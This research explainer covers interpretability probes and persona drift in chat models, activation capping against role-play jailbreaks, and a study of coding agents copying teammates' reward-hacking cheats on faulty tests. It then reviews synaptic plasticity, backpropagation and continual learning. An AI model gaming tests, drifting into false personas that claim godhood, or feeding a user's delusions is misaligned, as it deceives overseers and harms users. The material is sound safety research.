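φ is the probe's score for how factual an answer looks, and the sum runs over the questions q. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3. If the scores change places, it adds −3.

In a warm-up test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of false answers followed. By the end the margin had turned negative, so the probe now classified false answers as factual. A probe for ethical answers flipped too. Both probes might have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples and retrained the factuality probe to identify the true answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

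They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

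| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Some philosophers would dispute the researchers' decision to count denying consciousness as the factual answer, so the chakras result is easier to interpret. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma wrote itself had much the same effect as the replayed one.

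Fiction had less effect when the text made clear that it was fiction. The margin hardly moved after the model had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin recovered substantially but not completely.

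Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations follow the role it is playing, and that its underlying knowledge may not have changed. The rapid reversals are consistent with this explanation. Even after the opposite-day training, the probe may be measuring something closer to what the current speaker would affirm than to truth. Either way, a lie detector tested on short prompts could fail in a long conversation.

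Steering can become unreliable too. The researchers found another direction, just before the answer, that pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same direction pushed it towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it worked as usual. The flips were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in one with 4 billion. The study covers only a few conversations and doesn't identify the mechanism behind the changes.

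### Drifting away from the assistant

A conversation can temporarily bring out a persona, just as fine-tuning can strengthen one in the weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three open chat models to play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and recorded their average activations in each. They define the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation when a model answers as itself minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to invent a human past or another name. In pretrained models, steering towards the assistant end brings out helpful human characters such as therapists. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, because it need not be the single correct direction for the assistant.

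Lu and colleagues tested how far conversations move a model by using other models to simulate users, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

Most of this apparent gradual drift may come from what the user has just written. The latest message alone predicted the position of the next reply well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). A therapy conversation could therefore move further along the axis simply because the user's messages become more emotional.

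Models further from the assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, but distance alone didn't decide it. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, and the demon complied more often. *Activation capping* limits the drift by replacing the activation h with

h_new = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled here to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 3 and h · v is 1, the formula adds 2v. If h · v is already above 3, nothing changes. Capping several layers cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. In one simulated conversation that Anthropic describes, a Qwen model began to encourage a user's delusions about awakening an AI, and capping prevented it.

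Much longer sessions can change a model's manner even when the subject is code. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model that claims to have no preferences in a new chat might choose Python in the copied session. They tested one session on 23 models, and 17 became clearly less assistant-like than they were after meaningless text of the same length. Across all the sessions, the shift was already present at the earliest point tested and didn't grow. Its size is uncertain because the models used to judge the answers gave different results, in some cases even for its direction. These are measurements of behaviour, so they don't conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps activations near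 the assistant end.

### Agents that copy a cheat

A model's context can also include other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with fixed weights.

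When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The acceptance mark contributed to this effect, since adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. But the example had an effect even without approval, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Agents may therefore get both permission and a working method from the file. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

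Almost all of this evidence is behavioural. Vaid probed the internals of only one model, the small open Llama 3.1 8B, and not those of GPT-5.6 Luna or the other commercial models. On the probe's scale, 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the model represents acceptance as permission.

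### What outlasts the context

The new geometry, the flipped answers and the drift from the assistant all disappear when a new conversation starts with an empty context. Saved notes can carry some of a conversation's effect into the next one, but much of it was lost in Vaid's experiments. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not.

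Coding tools regularly compress a long session so that work can continue, but this isn't the same as ending the context. Across 169 such compressions, Ding and colleagues found almost no change in how assistant-like the models were. Real text from unrelated sessions caused a similar shift away from the usual assistant manner, so the text that survives compression may be enough to maintain the shift. A short reminder that the model is an AI assistant, with an example of the expected format, largely restored its usual manner.

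Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

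## How do synapses change in a brain, and how does that differ from gradient descent?

A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but a brain has no separate training period. Its *synapses*, the connections between neurons, can strengthen or weaken while an animal is acting, which neuroscientists call *synaptic plasticity*. Brains and artificial networks both face the problem of *credit assignment*, or determining which of their many connections contributed to an error and whether each should become stronger or weaker.

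### What backpropagation sends backwards

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. A small network can represent this with two layers of weights. An input neuron for the sight of the river connects with weight u to a hidden neuron, which connects to a sound output with weight a and a smell output with weight b. If the network is linear and the input and all three weights are 1, both outputs are 1.

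One day the bear smells salmon but has an ear injury and hears nothing. The error, which is the target minus the output, is −1 for sound and 0 for smell. Weight a leads straight to the wrong output, so its share of the error is easy to calculate. Weight u affects the outputs only through the hidden neuron. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to calculate gradients, handles this by sending each output error back through the weight that produced it:

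hidden error = a × (sound error) + b × (smell error) = 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −1

Each weight then changes by the product of the learning rate, the error of the neuron it leads to, and the activity of the neuron it comes from. With a learning rate of 0.2, u and a both fall to 0.8, while b stays at 1.

It is hard to see how a brain could do this literally. The hidden error depends on a and b, but signals cross most synapses in only one direction, so the brain would need separate return connections of matching strength. The hidden error is also negative, and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) adds that backpropagation needs a separate backward phase, whereas neural circuits run continuously. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points out that the network also has to store its activations until the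 backward phase uses them. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

The need for matching return connections may be the least serious of these problems. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites work in which deep networks learned with return connections whose weights only roughly matched the forward ones. Song and colleagues describe how a match could develop. If a forward connection and its return connection always receive the same changes, and their old strengths gradually decay, any initial difference between them fades.

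### Two neurons active together

The best-known biological rule goes back to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a synapse becomes stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In its simplest form, the change in strength is

Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is the learning rate. Everything in the formula is available at the synapse. However, the formula contains no error. In the bear's case, it would strengthen the connection to the hidden neuron whether or not the bear heard water.

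Under *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP), a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires shortly after. In many models, the effect shrinks exponentially with the gap between the two spikes. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the maximum effect, and a gap of one second gives practically none.

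That is too short for much of what animals learn, such as associating two events several seconds apart. Madar, Milstein and colleagues, in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, add that STDP needs many pairings of spikes to produce a robust change. They also cite experiments in which pairs of single spikes had no effect at natural calcium levels, but bursts did.

### A third factor

*Three-factor rules* can connect an action to a reward that comes later. Joint activity leaves a temporary chemical mark at the synapse, called an *eligibility trace*, and the strength changes only if a modulator such as dopamine arrives before the trace fades:

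Δw = η M e

Here e is the trace and M is the modulator signal. If a trace decays with a time constant of one second, about 14% remains when a reward arrives two seconds later. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) cites evidence that dopamine and other modulators act on such traces in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

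A modulator that spreads widely gives many synapses roughly the same signal. If the bear's disappointment lowered M below zero, the connections for sound and smell would both weaken, because both were active. A shared signal can still guide learning if neural activity varies at random, because a synapse can strengthen when chance increases in its activity coincide with better outcomes. The policy gradient that Cursor used to train its Tab model also uses one reward for all the weights. But when thousands of neurons vary at once, most of the variation in reward is unrelated to any one synapse, so learning is slow. According to *Diffusing Blame*, nobody has shown that dopamine-linked STDP or similar reward-modulated rules can train deep networks on standard tests of continuous movement control.

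### One event that creates a place field

Some neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire only when an animal is in a particular place, called the neuron's *place field*. Madar and colleagues describe how Bittner and colleagues discovered a different form of plasticity in these cells, in papers from 2015 and 2017. Bittner's team recorded from single neurons while mice ran on a treadmill with sensory cues. Sometimes a silent neuron fired a burst along with a *plateau potential*, a long electrical event in its dendrites (the branches that receive input). On later laps, the neuron fired near the place where this had happened.

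The researchers could also create a place field by injecting current into a neuron when the animal reached the same spot on each of a few laps. In brain slices, a plateau strengthened synapses that had been active more than a second earlier. It also strengthened synapses that were active afterwards, but over a shorter interval. This form of plasticity is called *behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity* (BTSP).

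If the plateau affects inputs from a window of three seconds, a mouse running at 10 cm per second covers 30 cm in that time, and one running at 30 cm per second covers 90 cm. The rule therefore predicts that faster running produces wider place fields, and experiments found that it does.

Experimenters usually repeat the artificial stimulation about five times, so it is less certain how reliably one event is enough to create a place field. But natural place fields often appear suddenly. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent neurons acquired place fields within a single lap, after an average of about 23 laps without one.

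BTSP can also weaken synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that the direction of change depends on a synapse's current strength. A simple rule with this property is

Δw = p (1 − w) − d w

where strength runs from 0 to 1. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.3, a weak synapse of 0.1 rises by 0.42 and a strong one of 0.9 falls by 0.22. A plateau away from an existing place field can therefore create a new field and weaken the old one.

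Unlike Hebb's rule, BTSP does not require the receiving neuron to have been firing already. The plateau makes the neuron respond to whatever inputs were recently active. Input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex triggers plateaus in the hippocampus, and O'Reilly describes this input as a special training signal. This mechanism may solve credit assignment over time for one layer of output neurons, but it doesn't explain how neurons several steps from the output would get the right signal.

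### Different rules in one neuron

A single neuron can also follow more than one rule for changing its synapses. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) studied pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in mice as they learned. These cells have *basal* dendrites near the cell body and *apical* dendrites that extend towards the brain's surface. The researchers followed the neurons with two-photon imaging, a kind of microscopy that works in living brains (UC San Diego, *Groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*).

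Basal synapses tended to become stronger if they were active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb proposed. Apical synapses became stronger if they were active together with nearby synapses. To test whether apical strengthening depended on firing, the researchers blocked the neurons' spikes. This reduced strengthening at the basal synapses but did not affect it at the apical ones.

In the formula Δw = η x y, y is the neuron's output for a basal synapse and activity in a small part of one branch for an apical synapse. An artificial network usually applies one update formula to all its weights. The result describes which synapses change, but it doesn't show whether those changes reduce an error or what either rule achieves for the animal. It does make theories that give the two kinds of dendrite different jobs more plausible, including several in which basal dendrites receive ordinary input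 and apical dendrites receive feedback about how the neuron should change.

### The case for approximate gradients

O'Reilly argues that the cortex probably uses some form of backpropagation, because no other known method can train networks as capable as today's language models. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* agrees that no biologically plausible alternative yet matches backpropagation's scale and generality. The lack of a known alternative is a reason to look for backpropagation in brains, but it isn't evidence that they use it, because evolution may have found a method that engineers haven't.

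In a 2020 review that O'Reilly cites, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that feedback connections don't need to carry errors as such. They could change the activity of neurons, and each synapse could use the difference between the activity before and after. O'Reilly's own theory is of this kind. The cortex first produces a prediction, then the actual outcome arrives and feedback spreads its effects, all within about 200 milliseconds. Each synapse changes by

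Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where the minus signs mark activity during the prediction and the plus signs mark activity during the outcome. The error is the change over time, so no neuron has to fire at a negative rate.

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested this rule in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the input fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or the other rate for another 100. At the same time, they injected a weaker or stronger current into the receiving neuron to match. After ten repetitions they waited half an hour and measured the synapses' strength, with 1 as the level before stimulation:

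| Stimulation | Predicted change | Strength afterwards (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | stronger | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | weaker | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | none | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | none | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The first two patterns contain the same total stimulation, so a rule that depends only on the total can't explain why they had opposite effects. The evidence that steady stimulation causes no change is weaker, because with 11 or 12 cells in each of those groups, the measurements are also compatible with a modest strengthening. The experiment used hippocampal slices, whereas the theory is mainly about the neocortex. It also doesn't show whether a living brain alternates between prediction and outcome as the theory requires.

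### Teaching signals for individual neurons

Backpropagation gives each neuron its own error signal. To look for such signals in an animal, researchers need to know which way each neuron should change. But they usually don't know how individual neurons contribute to behaviour, as MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* explains.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by choosing how each neuron would contribute to the task. They picked eight or ten neurons in each mouse's cortex and randomly split them into two equal groups. Activity in one group, P+, turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other, P−, turned it away. The mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn sugar water. All six mice improved over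 two weeks.

The researchers measured calcium signals, which rise when a neuron is active, near the cell body and far out along the apical dendrite. They fitted a line to predict the size of the dendritic signal from the signal near the cell body, then measured how far each event fell above or below the line. In P+ neurons, dendritic signals were relatively large while the error was shrinking and relatively small while it was growing. P− neurons showed the opposite pattern. One signal broadcast to all the neurons would have affected both groups in the same way, so this difference is good evidence for signals that match each neuron's role.

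The researchers then used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and learning suffered. This suggests that the dendritic signals are necessary for learning, although the treatment also made the neurons less active overall, which could have interfered with the task in other ways. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only help control activity from moment to moment.

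The signals also differ from those in standard backpropagation because they followed whether the error was rising or falling, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues think the signals could also fit *target propagation*, a method that gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. They don't know whether the brain calculates these signals separately in each area or passes them from one area to the next, as backpropagation would. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action, correction* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) also reports differences between dendrites and cell bodies in the mouse frontal cortex.

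Theories differ on where the brain would represent errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cortex in which some neurons represent the input and others represent errors. The model learns continuously, without separate phases, and approximates backpropagation across many areas. In the paper's simulations, models that calculate errors within dendrites stopped working beyond two areas. As evidence for error neurons, the paper cites many recordings of neurons that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected. O'Reilly thinks separate error neurons are unlikely, because cortical neurons are so densely interconnected and there is no significant evidence of the necessary separation. A neuron that responds to surprise could be signalling an error, but its activity could also reflect a change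 in what the cortex represents.

### Changing the activity first

Song and colleagues argue that brains use a different principle, *prospective configuration*. Neurons first settle into the activity that would give the right output, and then the synapses change to make that activity more likely next time. This happens in *predictive coding networks*, where activity changes to reduce an energy made up of every neuron's squared prediction error. For the bear it is

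E = ½(h − u)² + ½(sound − a h)² + ½(smell − b h)²

where h is the activity of the hidden neuron. With sound fixed at 0, smell at 1 and every weight still at 1, the energy is lowest when h is 2/3. The hidden neuron now predicts too little smell, an error of 1/3, so b increases. Backpropagation left b alone. The next table compares one step of each method, with a learning rate of 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration so that both correct the sound by about the same amount:

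| | u | a | b | Sound expected next time | Salmon smell expected next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Backpropagation also reduces the bear's correct expectation of salmon by a fifth, because u affects both outputs. Prospective configuration offsets most of this reduction by strengthening b.

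In simulations, Song and colleagues found that the reduced interference helped most when a network had to learn from one example at a time, as animals do. Networks trained alternately on two sets of clothing images also forgot less of each set. These tasks were small by the standards of current AI, and letting the activity settle before each update takes a lot of computation.

They also compared both methods with human behaviour. In one earlier experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. People learned that the push came from one side when the background was blue and from the other when it was red. After a single trial that paired the "blue" push with a red background, their movements changed with a blue background as well as a red one.

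A small network trained by backpropagation could not reproduce this. Its hidden neuron for the blue context was inactive during the trial, and the weight change is proportional to activity, so the network learned nothing about that context. With prospective configuration, the push partly activated the blue-context neuron before the weights changed. Larger networks gave the same result. This is evidence against plain backpropagation in a network without feedback, but weaker evidence against gradient-based learning in general, since a brain could infer the context with feedback connections and still use gradients to adjust its synapses.

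The two principles can also be hard to tell apart. If the two output terms in the bear's energy count for only a hundredth as much, h settles at 0.99, u and a decrease by nearly equal amounts, and b hardly changes, almost as in backpropagation. Max and colleagues describe predictive coding and backpropagation as closely related solutions to credit assignment. In O'Reilly's theory, too, feedback changes the activity before the synapses change. Experiments may therefore need to measure how much activity changes before plasticity begins, as well as whether it changes.

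### Local rules and unknown objectives

A rule that uses only information at the synapse can still follow a gradient. In prospective configuration, the weight changes descend the gradient of E once the activity has settled. Hebb's rule performs gradient ascent on the neuron's squared output, whether or not a larger output helps the animal. For a neuron with output y = wx, the slope of ½y² with respect to w is xy, which is Hebb's formula apart from the learning rate.

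Researchers therefore learn little from showing that synapses follow some gradient unless they also know the *objective*, the quantity that the changes improve. Engineers choose the loss for an artificial network, but no known result establishes what a brain would be minimising, or whether it has a single objective. Francioni and colleagues could specify the reward in their task, but not everything else that the mouse's brain might have been optimising. The mice improved mainly by quieting the P− neurons while the P+ neurons stayed about as active, and the neurons that were most active at the start quietened most. The researchers note that this solution is energy-efficient, so the changes may have served to save energy as well as to earn sugar water.

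## Why do brains keep learning for decades when networks forget or lose the ability to learn?

Besides catastrophic forgetting, a network that keeps training can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. They detect it by giving the network a new task and checking whether it learns as well as it would have earlier in training.

A network can forget what it learned and also lose the ability to relearn it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used RL to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million, it was failing every attempt, although the task had not changed. The network had forgotten a good way of walking and could no longer relearn one.

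### Two thousand image tasks

To study plasticity separately from forgetting, Dohare and colleagues made a long series of equally difficult tasks from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The researchers trained it for 250 passes through 1,200 images, tested it on 200 new ones, and moved on to another pair. Between tasks, they reset the weights leading into the two output units and kept the rest. They never tested the network on old pairs, so a falling score meant that it was learning new ones less well.

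The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network or worse. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports a drop from 89% to 77%. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

A network can lose the ability to learn even when it keeps training on the old data. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on all the earlier classes. Its previous training helped up to 40 classes, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same images.

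Dohare and colleagues looked for the cause in a network that learned 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Three things changed as it lost plasticity:

- Up to 25% of its units died, meaning that they gave zero for every input. A dead unit has a gradient of zero, so training can't change its incoming weights.
- The average size of its weights kept growing. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so that no single step size suits them all.
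- The activations of its hidden units became less varied, which the researchers measured with the *effective rank*.

The effective rank comes from the singular values of a table of activations:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ ln pₖ )

where pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.18, so most of the units add almost nothing.

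These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss worse but left all three measurements about the same.

### Replacing little-used units

A new network starts with small random weights, and training gradually removes that variety. *Continual backpropagation* keeps restoring some of it. The method combines ordinary gradient steps with a running score of how useful each unit is:

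new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |activation| × Σ |outgoing weights|

The method occasionally resets the unit with the lowest utility. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset hardly disturbs the network's output. Because the zero outgoing weights also give the unit a utility of zero, the method protects it from another reset until it has had time to learn. In a layer of 512 units, the researchers replaced only about one unit every 200 updates.

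With this change, the networks kept their plasticity in both image experiments. Earlier learning was still helping on the 5,000th ImageNet task, where a network trained this way reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, while a completely new network needed about 125.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires adding a random component to gradient descent. Their results only partly support this. A penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks, but it was not enough on the scrambled digits or in one of the walking tasks. Continual backpropagation also does nothing to prevent forgetting, since its utility score is calculated only from current data.

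### Plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. The transformers had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

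At first, practice on other languages often made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model started to get worse at it. The two smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger lasts about 6.7 times as long. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, more than 20 times the size of any model they trained, it gives about 9 trillion tokens. The effect was also small enough that differences between the languages often hid it.

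Three small models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found some of the same signs inside the models as in the image networks. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the MLP units were nearly inactive. But a 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity even though its share of inactive units didn't grow, so the cause remains unknown.

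They see support for their formula in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, but Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile, so that random noise of a fixed size in the weights does more damage. Much of the harm they measured was therefore greater forgetting during fine-tuning, rather than an inability to learn.

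How developers train a model also affects how well it learns later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), stronger weight decay during pretraining, which pulls the weights harder towards zero, led to larger gains from fine-tuning. Some base models that started out worse ended up better after fine-tuning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that too much supervised fine-tuning leaves a model with little room to improve under reinforcement learning. A few rounds of training may do little harm, though. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), later tasks became only mildly harder to learn for a small Qwen chat model fine-tuned on three tasks in a row.

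### Fast and slow memory

A brain has to store single events quickly without disturbing what it already knows. A driver needs to remember where the car is parked today, and also to learn over the years which streets usually have spaces. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that different parts of the brain do these two jobs, a theory called *complementary learning systems*. The hippocampus learns quickly and gives even similar events distinct patterns of activity. The neocortex learns slowly, with overlapping patterns that capture what events have in common. According to *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*, the hippocampus then "teaches" the cortex during offline periods such as sleep, mixing new experiences with old ones.

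Recordings from animals support the idea of replay. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how hippocampal cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place repeat their patterns faster during rest and sleep. Most of this replay happens during brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites experiments in which disrupting the ripples impaired later recall, and one in which prolonging them improved memory. Replay also occurs while animals are awake, when it may help with planning, so it probably has more than one purpose.

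Researchers are less certain how much memory moves from the hippocampus to the cortex. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes rival theories in which some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) use a network model to argue, in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, that only some memories should move to the cortex, because unregulated transfer can harm generalisation.

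Engineers use a similar method called a *replay buffer*, which stores past examples and mixes them into later training. Its main drawback is that the buffer has to grow with the number of tasks.

### Protecting important connections

Brains may also protect old skills by making certain synapses harder to change, which neuroscientists call *synaptic consolidation*. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches that grow when the synapse strengthens. When a mouse learns a skill, some spines enlarge and stay enlarged for months, even if the mouse learns other tasks. To test whether the skill depends on these spines, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink them in mice that had learned to balance on a rotating rod. The mice lost the skill, according to *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity*.

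Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this idea into a training method called *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). After a network has learned task A, EWC estimates how important each weight is to that task. While the network learns task B, a penalty pulls every weight back towards its old value, with more force on the important ones:

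loss = loss on task B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,A)²

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ,A is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ is the weight's *Fisher information*, which is high if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the network's output probabilities.

Suppose a network has two weights, both 1 after task A, with importances of 10 and 0.1. Task B needs the weights to add up to 4, and its loss is half the squared error. With λ at 1, training ends here:

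| Penalty | Final weights | Sum (target 4) | Rise in task A loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 and 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.05 |
| Same average strength on both weights | 1.28 and 1.28 | 2.57 | 0.41 |
| EWC | 1.02 and 2.80 | 3.82 | 0.16 |

EWC barely changes the important weight and adjusts the other one instead. With the equal penalty, the network learns task B poorly and still forgets more than it does with EWC. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on scrambled digits. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, with up to one point per game for human-level play. Its total score never reached 1 without EWC, but with EWC it learned several games. The network also had a replay buffer for each game, so EWC was not its only form of memory.

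EWC still works on small problems. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original paper, found that it greatly reduced forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits but made new learning slightly worse. However, EWC can estimate the importance of weights poorly. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) traces this to vanishing gradients. If a network gives the right answer probability p, the gradient for that answer's score is 1 − p. A common estimate of F squares this gradient, which gives 0.25 at 50% confidence but only 0.0001 at 99%. The weights behind the network's most confident answers can therefore look unimportant.

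A corrected version of EWC in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) beat ordinary EWC by 2 percentage points on a series of image tasks, but its new way of estimating each weight's importance made little difference on language tasks. Both versions calculate importance once, at the end of the old task, and don't update it as the network changes. *When to Review* (2026) leaves EWC out of its main experiments because such penalties require far more computing resources at the scale of language models. Papers on language models now often include EWC mainly as a baseline, as *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) does.

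### People overwrite old rules too

People also lose old knowledge when they learn something similar. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun et al., 2025), 305 people and matching neural networks learned the same tasks in the same order. In task A, they learned where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. A single rule linked the two seasons, for example that the winter position is always 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one. Task B had six new plants and a rule that was the same for one group, 30 degrees different for the "Near" group, and 180 degrees different for the "Far" group. Everyone then returned to task A, without feedback on the winter positions.

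The Near networks started task B well because they could reuse most of what they had learned, but when they returned to task A, they applied the task B rule to the old plants. The Far networks learned task B more slowly and forgot nothing. The two groups differed because the Near networks' hidden activations represented both tasks in the same two-dimensional space, so changing one changed the other, while the Far networks added a second space perpendicular to the first.

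On average, people showed the same pattern. The Near group found task B easier than the Far group did, but was more likely to use the wrong rule afterwards. The effect was weaker than in the networks. Of the Near participants who learned task B, 47.5% mostly used its rule when they returned to task A, and the rest went back to the original rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group "lumpers" and the second "splitters".

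They could produce similar groups of networks by changing the size of the initial weights. Small initial weights lead to *rich* learning, in which the network builds compact representations of the task's structure. Large ones lead to *lazy* learning, in which it relies on its initial random representations and keeps the plants more distinct. In this table, 1 is perfect accuracy and random answers would average 0.5:

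| Measurement | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the start of task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
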